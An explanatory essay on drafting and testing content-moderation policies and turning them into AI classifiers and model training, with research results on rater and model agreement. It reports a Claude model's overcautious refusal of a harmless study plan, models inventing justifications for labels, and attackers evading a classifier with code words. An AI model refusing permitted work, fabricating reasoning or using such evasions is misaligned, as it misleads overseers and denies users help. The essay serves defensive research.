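The rewritten harassment rule, for example, says a person must not "continue contact" after someone has asked for it to stop. Suppose a woman tells her former boyfriend to stop writing, and he replies, "OK. I've left your keys with your sister." One model flags his reply and another doesn't, and their explanations both cite the words "continue contact". The drafter thinks the reply is harmless and adds to the rule, "One practical message after the request is allowed."

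This change causes an error in the next run. The test set includes a man who opens a new account for every message and gives a practical excuse each time. The models used to flag him, but now they treat each message as the one message the rule allows. The drafter therefore adds that messages from all of a person's accounts count together.

The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts labelled a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labelled the same ones without seeing their answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasons, clarified the policy and repeated the process. OpenAI says this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. Comparing a model's labels with those of people who know what the policy is for can also reveal wording that is clear but wrong, which comparing models with each other may not.

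Berlin and Swanda have automated more of the work with an AI agent that samples 200 to 300 conversations, traces each disagreement to a section of the document and drafts a correction. A person then accepts, changes or rejects each draft. Most suggestions for the harassment document were useful, but some conflicted with earlier rulings.

The third step needs a person because neither model is reliably right. When Majumdar and colleagues compared two models' conflicting decisions about Bluesky posts, they preferred different models for different types of disagreement.

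Dong and colleagues found that asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is works poorly. They wrote 20 university policies on speech and measured how much people disagreed when applying each one to real campus incidents. When a model played a range of raters and judged concrete cases, its ranking of the policies by ambiguity had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly did much worse. On another set of policies, designed so that how clear a policy sounded was a poor guide to how much people disagreed when applying it, the direct ratings were nearly the reverse of the correct order.

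For each case, their raters answered whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. If a school bans AI for homework and a student uses AI to quiz herself, both answers may be "no". A drafter can ask models the same two questions to find cases that a rule doesn't address.

### Do the same items divide people?

The loop is most useful if wording that divides models also divides people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), using 14 labelling tasks based on published political science studies. Each researcher labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 models followed the same instructions.

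In the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, two randomly chosen models would disagree on about 7.5% of the texts that the humans labelled unanimously, and on 25% of the texts that the humans disagreed on. The gap was nearly as large in the other seven tasks.

For one task, the researchers also rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and exclusions. Agreement among the human labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. That probably overstates the benefit, because the labellers had written the new instructions and were seeing the texts for the second time. Several recent models, which had neither advantage, reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

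Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people label a small random sample first, then using disagreements between models to choose what else to review. They would drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its disagreements may only show that it is weak.

### Cisco's results

Berlin and Swanda gave their full documents to human raters and AI models and compared how often each group of three failed to agree on the user's intent. The 392 items came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI models. The item counts in brackets are approximate.

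| Not unanimous, per 1,000 items | Three humans | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 (17 items) | 37.9 (15 items) |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 (118 items) | 84.2 (33 items) |
| Hate speech | 23.0 (9 items) | 13.5 (5 items) |

The differences for harassment and hate speech are two and four items, which could easily be chance. The difference for non-violent crime is large, but much of it may come from requests about piracy. About 100 of the requests resembled "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" The document lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four raters didn't flag these requests. If the rater who did flag them was in the group of three, piracy accounts for most of the human disagreement, and a short reminder might have prevented that disagreement.

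The second experiment used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Six models labelled 1,200 conversations per category, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with the full document. The table shows how often the other five disagreed with Opus 4.6 about whether the user intended harassment.

| Disagreements with Opus 4.6, per 1,000 conversations | Paragraph | Full document |
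|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| Safeguard 20B | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The paper's headline claim that full documents cut disagreement by a factor of up to 57 comes from the first row. For intent in the other two categories, they cut it by a factor of about two to seven.

The base rate for harassment was 0.88%, or 8.8 conversations in every 1,000. With the short definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed on more than twice that number, so at least one of them was flagging many harmless conversations. The full document largely stopped this by explicitly excluding things like fiction and insults aimed at the AI. But even a model that never flagged anything would disagree with a perfect one on only 8.8 conversations per 1,000.

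Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's system had marked as suspicious and 1,000 that it hadn't, then weighted the results by the base rate. If suspicious conversations make up 8.8 of every 1,000, each one in the sample counts for 8.8 / 200 = 0.044, and each of the others counts for about 1. To differ on only 0.4 per 1,000, the two models must have agreed on all 1,000 unmarked conversations and differed on about nine of the suspicious ones.

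Nine disagreements is a lot when as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the full document. If one model flagged 16 and the other differed on nine, their positive agreement was at most 32 / 41, or 0.78. The document therefore seems to have been very good at preventing false alarms, but the evidence that models agree on actual harassment is much weaker.

Berlin and Swanda also work for the part of Cisco that builds such systems. They haven't released the documents, because these describe harmful behaviour in detail, so outsiders can't check whether the rulings are sensible.

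### Consistent but wrong

A model using the first version of the harassment document scored an F1 of only 0.47 against human labels on HarmBench. The raters had labelled about 40 of the items as harassment, and the model missed 26 of them, including 23 that all four raters had labelled as harassment. In 17 of the 26 misses, the user wanted defamatory material about a named politician. In another six, the target was generic, as in "bully a child".

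The model may have followed the document, since the document excluded political criticism of public figures and required an identifiable target. The loop produced several narrow changes from other data, which raised F1 to 0.65, but the model still missed about 19 of the 40.

The human labels can also be wrong. Berlin and Swanda found that some raters flagged political criticism without applying the document's tests. The company has to decide whether an invented scandal about a politician counts as harassment. But if every model follows the exclusion, the models will never disagree about it, and the loop won't reveal the question. A comparison with human labels, as in OpenAI's version, will reveal it.

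### How suspicious to be of the user

Even when given the full documents, the three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous cases, in which each model relied on a different passage of the same document. Common causes included role-play about real people, slurs in educational discussions, and an AI assistant that abused its user.

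The choice of passage often depended on how suspicious to be of the user. One user asked, "how do people smoke meth?" GPT-5.4 classified this as a request for help with drug use, while Opus 4.6 classified it as a factual question. The document treats a similar question about pirating software as factual, but meth is more dangerous. The document's instruction for doubtful cases didn't settle which classification was right.

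A drafter could try a more concrete default, such as "Assume a lawful purpose unless another part of the request conflicts with it." The question about meth would then be allowed. The user who wanted to build a botnet "for learning" would be flagged, because he also wanted it to be hard to detect, which he wouldn't need on his own equipment. Nobody has tested whether a sentence like this makes models agree more often.

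Some disagreements don't come from the wording. When GPT-5.4 Nano ignored exclusions, for example, it treated fictional characters as real targets and people who waste scammers' time as criminals. Adding a ruling for each of these mistakes would lengthen a document that the model already doesn't follow reliably. Others may be random variation, because Berlin and Swanda ran each model only once.

### Comparing two wordings of one policy

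A team can also find unclear passages with a single model, by giving it the same policy in different words. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call this "binocular labelling". They used it to write policies for training CoPE, a small model that labels content under whatever policy it receives. It works as follows:

1. Someone drafts a policy. A language model rewrites it, changing as many words as possible while keeping the meaning, and a person tidies up the result.
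2. A labelling model applies both versions to the same items.
3. People review only the items whose labels differ, and decide which label fits the original policy better.
4. They clarify the original, have a model reword the new draft, and repeat the process.
5. They stop when the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeds 0.9. If each version flags 100 items, this means that more than 90 are the same.

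Suppose the harassment rule prohibits urging others to "confront" someone, and the rewritten version uses "go after" instead. A resident posts, "Come to Saturday's meeting and tell the councillor what you think of her." The model flags this under the first version but not the second. The drafter now knows that "confront" might cover ordinary political protest and can add an exclusion.

This method saves a lot of reviewing because most items get the same label under both versions. But matching labels can both be wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues used one GPT-4-based tool to apply both versions, so a word it misinterpreted both times would produce no mismatch. A mismatch can also mean that the rewording changed the policy's meaning, in which case the original wording may be fine.

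The paper also describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among humans, although the procedure compares two sets of model labels, and people might agree less than models do. The team avoided policies that depend on an author's intentions, so the method is untested on the rules that probably need it most.

### Scoring and rewriting ambiguous rules

He and colleagues gave each rule in their study an ambiguity score. A panel judges whether a conversation complies with the rule. If p is the share of the panel that says "yes", the disagreement is:

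H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. A panel of five that splits four to one scores 0.72. The rule's overall score is the average H across all conversations.

The researchers tested two remedies borrowed from law. The first leaves the rule unchanged but tells the models how to interpret it. They tried 12 strategies, including a narrow reading that keeps to the words and a broad one that considers the rule's purpose. Under the harassment rule, a broad reading would treat "We know which school your children go to" as a threat, but a narrow one might not. Without instructions, the models usually leaned towards broad readings, though not for every rule.

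The researchers tested the strategies with five models and the five rules on which those models had disagreed most. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no strategy to follow. Some rules benefited from many of the strategies and others from only a few. But a team can't tell from lower disagreement which strategy is right, because a narrow reading and a broad one could each produce consistent labels, even though the two sets of labels contradict each other.

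The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed ten new versions at a time, and a larger one judged difficult conversations with each version under all 12 strategies. The version with the least disagreement went on to the next round. In a variant, the researchers trained the small model to produce better rewrites and penalised large edits. On 5,000 new conversations, the best rewrites reduced the scores of five rules from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

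These are large improvements, but at least one rewrite achieved its score by weakening the rule. The original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while the new one only forbids answers that "promote or condone" them. An answer that only gives a soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a strict reader would say it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. Yet most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change in this rule's meaning.

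A team can catch such changes by listing every item whose majority label differs between the old and new versions. It should also test the new version on other models and on people. He and colleagues didn't test agreement this way. They used the same model to choose between the rewrites and to judge the final versions, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model.

### Mistakes that models share

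Models from different companies learn from much of the same material, so they may all misread a rule in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how independent nine models from seven families are. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people.

If the mistakes of k models have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth this many independent models:

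n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping data, the correlation between models was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the style of the prompt didn't remove their shared mistakes. Waiting for better models may not help, because both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

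How much this harms the loop depends on how many mistakes occur on items where all the models agree, since nobody reviews those. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, the models were unanimous on 319 and wrong on about 29 of them. The majority was wrong on about 280 items in total, so at least one model dissented on around 90% of its mistakes. Someone who reviewed every disagreement could have found those mistakes, but would have had to read 681 items, because the test deliberately included many that divide people. With a content standard, most items are easy, and the share of mistakes that stay hidden could be higher or lower.

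Berlin and Swanda partly address the problem of shared mistakes by using disagreement to find faults in the text, without treating agreement as proof that the text is clear. Shared mistakes still cause the loop to miss some faults, but they don't invalidate the ones it finds.

To look for mistakes among the unanimous labels, people can label a random sample of those items themselves. If 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

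### Who gets to interpret the rules

Some critics object to giving models this role at all. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that moderation also involves discussing difficult cases, hearing appeals and letting a community's norms develop. They also warn that volunteers who stop applying their own rules may lose the knowledge they need to revise them, and that a community might start rewording its rules to suit the model. Because a model can't take responsibility for a decision either, they conclude that models should only assist people. The paper reports no experiment, but most of its objections are about who should hold power over a community, and more accurate models wouldn't resolve them.

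The loop partly addresses them, because people still decide what the rules should be. Clearer wording may also help people as well as models, since the rewritten instructions in the political science study seem to have helped both.

Cisco's harassment document is harder to defend. It is too long for raters to apply reliably, and the company hasn't published it. Customers receive documentation that AI generates from it, but someone whose message the safeguard blocks can't read or dispute the actual rulings. A company could publish the rulings without the most harmful examples.

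Reviewing only disagreements also means that staff rarely see ordinary cases, which could cause the loss of knowledge that Neumann and colleagues fear. Labelling the random sample of unanimous items would give staff some of that experience back. Appeals should also stay open, and the team can add successful ones to its test set. Some will involve cases on which every model agreed, which reviewing only disagreements would miss.

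## Turning the labels into classifiers and model training

Once people and models read a standard in much the same way, a team can turn it into a working safeguard by four routes.

| Route | Labels it needs | When the policy changes | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the text to a general model | A few hundred, for testing | Edit the text | New or fast-changing rules, modest volume |
| Train a model to follow any policy | Many, made under many different policies | Edit the text | Several policies, or customers who write their own |
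| Train a classifier for one policy | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Relabel and retrain | A stable policy and a very large volume |
| Train the assistant's own answers | Scores for answers | Retrain the assistant | Requests that deserve a careful or partial answer |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends having a model read the policy when the harm is new or changing, when a developer has too few examples to train on, or when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier. The drawback is that this kind of checking can take a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate.

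Developers can combine the routes. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and sends only what they flag to a slower model that reads the policy. The classifiers must miss very little, because nothing they miss reaches the slower model.

A team on the first route can also add past decisions to the prompt. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tried this with Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary language but return only a choice, a score or a probability. For each post, they retrieved the five most similar past cases. The cases generally helped Jev pick the right rule. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless posts. So a team that adds past cases should check that the model has become better at telling the two apart, and hasn't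 only started flagging more or fewer posts.

### Making a model read the policy

A model given a policy can still label content by patterns it has already learned instead of by the policy. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE with a method they call contradictory example training. Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and the correct label under that policy. The same content also appears under other policies, sometimes with the opposite label, so the model can't rely on the content alone to predict the label.

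Suppose the content is "We know which school your children go to." The correct label is "no violation" under a policy that bans only threats that mention violence, but "violates" under a policy that also bans implied threats. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it must get one of them wrong.

The team worked on seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. They kept the rest of the wording the same so that the model had to detect the one difference.

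They used these examples to train a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The model outputs only 0 or 1. The table compares its F1 scores with GPT-4o's on five of the subjects.

| | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
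| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE was not trained on the test policies or the test items. But many of the reference labels came from the same process as the training labels, so a high score may partly reflect CoPE having learned how that process tends to label. On Ethos, an outside collection of hate speech, the two models tied at 84%.

CoPE did worst on harassment, where it missed 22% of the violations and 31% of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o did even worse on this subject. All its flags were right, but it flagged so little that it found only 17% of the violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the data were inconsistent or the subject is harder.

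They had also made the task easier by their choice of policies. Every policy had to pass the 0.9 agreement threshold in binocular labelling, and none depended on an author's intentions. The 91% for hate speech therefore doesn't show how CoPE would handle "intended to intimidate", and it scored only 73% on harassment even without having to judge intent.

A team that wants to use a model like this should give it the version of the harassment rule that relies on indicators, such as contact after a request to stop. It also has to supply the whole conversation so that the input includes the request.

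### Rewarding correct decisions

CoPE learned by copying labels. With reinforcement learning, a model instead writes out its reasoning and decision several times, and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. OpenAI trained its internal tool Safety Reasoner this way, rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that use the same approach. They take any written policy and return a decision with their reasoning. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for them in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

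The figures below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first column, the model applied several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if every label was right. The other two columns are F1 scores on public datasets.

| | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
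| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The test behind the 46.3% score is hard because a model must get every policy right at once. With six policies, a model that got each one right 88% of the time, independently, would score about 46%. The first two rows make the most useful comparison because both models started out the same. The extra training added 14 points on the hard test and about 2.5 on each of the others. However, the hard test used OpenAI's own policies, so it may have resembled the training.

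The written reasoning makes a decision easier to check, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. A reviewer should compare it with the text before relying on it.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of labels a team needs. Researchers at Meta tested this on three real moderation tasks in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Good labels are slow to produce there because expert reviewers train for a couple of months and then produce a few hundred labels a week. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained to copy tens of thousands of labels.

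On one task, the researchers also had the untrained model answer each of 677 examples six times, then trained it on different groups of examples.

| Training examples | Number | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| The six answers differed | 61 | 0.88 |
| All six answers were right | 566 | 0.79 |
| All except those with six wrong answers | 601 | 0.86 |

The 61 examples did as well as the full set. The disagreement here is among one model's own answers, so we can't conclude anything from it about training on items that human raters disagree on.

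The training formula helps explain the result. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same example:

A = (R − average R) / spread of R

R is the attempt's reward. If every attempt gets the same reward, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that example.

The exact saving is less certain. The study reports 76 examples with six wrong answers, but 76, 61 and 566 add up to 703, not the total of 677. In another experiment on the same task with the same model, the best F1 was only 0.61. The three tasks are unnamed, so it isn't clear whether any depended on intent.

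I would be wary of discarding the examples that the model always gets wrong.

Some of their labels may be mistaken, but others may be the exceptions the team most needs to teach, such as a threat quoted in a news report. Someone should look at them first.

Rewarding only the final label also shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning. Liu and colleagues added rewards for length, for format and for reasoning that follows the policy. One model's F1 was 0.61 with these rewards and 0.49 with rewards for only accuracy and format, although the margins of error overlap. Some models also learned to invent plausible arguments for whatever label they expected to be right, so a wrong label can teach a model to justify a bad decision as well as make it.

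### Generating examples from written rules

A team can also have a model write the examples. Anthropic's method, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from a constitution that lists both harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, "purifying restricted chemicals" is on the harmful list and "explaining high-school chemistry" is on the harmless one. The steps are:

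1. A model without the usual safety training writes requests for the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
3. Models translate, reword and disguise the examples, using known tricks for getting past safeguards. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. The team trains one classifier on requests and another on answers, and adds a large pool of ordinary harmless material.

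The team knows what it asked the model to write, so nobody has to label the examples one by one. But the labels are only as good as the lists. A harmless list for harassment would need entries such as "reporting a threat that someone else sent" and "asking what to do about a threat". Without them, the classifier would probably block the councillor again.

A classifier built with a list of harmless content still makes mistakes near the boundary. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that Claude 4 Opus, which had such a classifier, refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

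The company Astroware AI concentrated on that boundary when it built *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for requests. For every harmful subcategory in its constitution, it generated a harmless twin on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary. An invented pair for the harassment rule might be:

- **Harmful:** "Write a note telling the councillor we know which school her children go to."
- **Harmless:** "Which laws apply if someone sends a councillor a note saying they know which school her children go to?"

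The developers also add the same disguises to both harmful and harmless requests. If "I'm a journalist" appears in both, the classifier can't use it as a sign of either.

They describe the twins as differing only in intent, but the two requests above also ask for different things. The harmless twins must not seek practical instructions. This rule probably makes the labels more reliable, since nobody has to guess at a motive. It also means the pairs don't include cases where two people make the same request for different reasons.

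An early version of the classifier learned to use language as a shortcut for detecting harm. The developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was unsafe. They fixed this by translating the harmless examples as well.

The smaller HaloGuard model has 0.8 billion parameters and averaged an F1 of 90.9% on seven public tests, compared with 87.0% for the best rival. Its biggest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. HaloGuard's own data included phrasing from both projects' training examples, so familiarity may explain part of the gain.

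The first version of Anthropic's classifier judged an answer on its own, which attackers exploited by having the model use code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavourings". The 2026 version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads the request and the answer together and labels the whole exchange. This would matter for harassment too. "It's the one on Mill Road" is harmless by itself, but not as the answer to "Which school do the councillor's children go to? I want to scare her."

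Labelling the whole exchange creates a difficulty because the classifier has to decide while the answer is still being written, and a harmful answer can start with an innocent sentence. The 2025 version applied the final label at every point in the answer. Training for one component of the new system gives more weight to the passages that most suggest harm, so that component can treat an innocent opening as innocent.

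The share of real traffic that the system would refuse fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. This drop can't be attributed to the new labels alone, because Anthropic also changed the underlying models and added a second stage of checking.

### What wrong labels do to a test

Every route depends on reference labels, at least for testing. Suppose 1,000 items include 30 true violations. The reference labels miss 10 of them and wrongly flag 10 harmless items. A perfect classifier would then get this result:

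| | Reference says "violates" | Reference says "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 20 | 10 |
| Classifier doesn't | 10 | 960 |

Its precision and recall both appear to be 20/30, or 67%, even though 98% of the reference labels are right. A classifier that had learned all the raters' mistakes would score 100%, so a team that trusted the test would choose it.

In training data, the pattern of labeling mistakes matters more than their number. If raters wrongly flag one news report in ten, the classifier still learns from the other nine that news is allowed. If they flag every report that quotes a threat, it learns that quoting a threat is a violation. Some labeling methods skew errors in one direction. For example, Balagopalan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on purely factual labels reported too many violations.

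The most efficient way to find wrong labels is to review the items whose labels differ from a good classifier's output. The table has 20 such items, all mislabelled. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's apparent failures and concluded that most of the harmful requests it seemed to have missed were mislabelled in the public tests.

That conclusion needs some caution because the developers judged the items by HaloGuard's own constitution, and the people who built the tests may have had a different standard in mind. Reviewing only failures can also raise a score but hardly ever lower it, because it misses items that the classifier and the test both got wrong. The review therefore doesn't establish that the corrected figures are a conservative lower bound, as the developers claim. A fairer check would include a random sample of the apparent successes.

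### Majority labels, soft labels and disputed items

When raters disagree, a team can train on the majority label, leave the item out, or use a soft label, which is the share of raters who said "violates". If three of five raters flag the manager's harsh work review, the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6.

A classifier usually gives a probability, p, that an item is a violation. Training adjusts p to make this penalty as small as possible, where q is the label:

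L = −q × log p − (1 − q) × log (1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p equals q, so training on the majority label pushes the classifier towards certainty that the review is harassment, while training on the soft label pushes it towards a 60% probability.

| | Majority label | Soft label | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work review, flagged by 3 of 5 | Teaches that it is a clear violation | Teaches that it is a close call | Teaches nothing about harsh reviews |
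| News report, wrongly flagged by 2 of 3 | Teaches the wrong rule | Teaches a weaker form of the wrong rule | May leave the news exclusion unlearned |
| Death threat, missed by 1 careless rater of 5 | Correct | Slightly too doubtful | Wastes a good example |

Soft labels suit descriptive labelling best. Under a prescriptive standard, some of the disagreement between raters is error, as the second and third rows show. The best remedy for the news report is a ruling and a new label. Soft labels can still help when a team has no time for rulings, since a classifier that returns 60% gives the platform a reason to send the item to a person. But three raters give only a crude measure of doubt, because the shares can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

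Leaving disputed items out of a test makes a classifier look better than it is. If it gets 97% of 900 undisputed items and 60% of 100 disputed items right, its overall accuracy is 93.3%. A team that dropped the disputed items would report 97%, so giving both figures is more honest.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Two classifiers trained on the same labels can get the same score on a test and still classify individual posts differently. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. The cause can be as trivial as the random number that sets a model's starting point before training.

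Suppose two classifiers are each right on 950 of 1,000 posts and have 20 mistakes in common. Each makes 30 mistakes that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 60 posts. Whether those posts stay up depends on which classifier the platform happens to deploy, and accuracy scores don't measure this disagreement. Gomez and colleagues see this inconsistency as a threat to free expression, partly because it varied with the subject of a post and was linked to social and demographic factors.

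A platform can reduce the problem by training several versions and sending a person the posts that the versions label differently. This is practical with small classifiers, though it won't catch mistakes that every version makes.

The differences between commercial systems are larger. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Google's Perspective API and general models such as GPT-4o. The systems often gave the same sentence very different hate speech scores, and the gaps were wider for some groups of people than for others. Some of this is because the companies define hate speech differently, but the effect on users is much the same whatever the cause.

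### Training the assistant's own answers

A classifier can only allow or block, but an assistant can also answer part of a request or answer it differently, so developers train that behaviour too. OpenAI has gradually shifted its methods from judging the request to judging the answer.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues broke good behaviour down into small statements that a model could check, such as whether a refusal contains a brief apology or sounds judgemental. The researchers added the score from these checks to the usual reward for helpfulness. The trained model reached an F1 of 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. The rules still depended on sorting requests into those the model should refuse and those it should answer.

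Later in 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches its reasoning models the text of the safety policies. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy in view. A grader that also has the policy keeps the best answers and the reasoning behind them. The developers then train the model on these without showing it the policy, so it has to recall the rules.

Neither method removes the need to guess what a user wants. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues tried to make that guess less important in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They score each answer for safety and for helpfulness, and multiply the two. Here are some invented scores for the user who asks the assistant to make an angry message to a former business partner "hit harder":

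| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a threat | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refuses without explanation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Writes a firm demand for the money, without threats | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. The third answer scores highest whether the user is honest or malicious, so the model doesn't have to infer the user's intent.

OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. In its own comparisons, safety improved most on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, the remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were more helpful.

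The method works less well when the harm depends on facts outside the answer. If Billy Counterman had asked an assistant for a cheerful good-morning message, any grader who looked only at the text would have given it the highest safety score. The model would have needed context showing that the recipient had blocked him many times. When the conversation includes such context, the grader has to consider it, so the standard must again account for intent.

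### Do the graders agree?

Training of this kind depends on a grader, usually another AI model, that uses the developer's rules to score the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether different graders would give the same verdicts. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and protecting the user's business. Three models then judged whether OpenAI's models had followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

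Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude and o3 agreed least often, at 68%, compared with about 51% if they had flagged answers at random at the same rates. The requests were meant to be difficult, so agreement on everyday answers is probably higher.

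Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a user wanted a bank's formula for approving loans, and the assistant gave a simplified teaching example. Claude graded this as acceptable education, while o3 graded it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. No grader was always the strictest, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by adjusting for one grader's general severity.

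The researchers also found rules that conflict. The Model Spec required models to "assume best intentions", but it also restricted dangerous information. When a request might come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, helping could break one rule and refusing the other. In the requests on which OpenAI's five models differed most, a majority of graders faulted all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models differed least. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the rules, which is plausible, though all five models can also fail on a hard request when the rules are clear.

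Answers that passed the check also varied in quality. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some also suggested lawful ways to stay safe, but the graders passed every answer.

OpenAI has since moved towards broader principles. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it organised the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It dropped much of the detailed advice on style but kept some firm limits. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover, which is close to Hart's point about the limits of rules.

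In Kaplow's terms, this shifts work from the people who draft the rules to whoever applies them, which in training includes the grader. Two graders can disagree more easily about "care" than about whether an answer contains a disclaimer. A developer could keep the assistant's principles broad and still give its graders a file of rulings on hard cases. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' test on the new text, with and without such a file, would show how much the rulings help.
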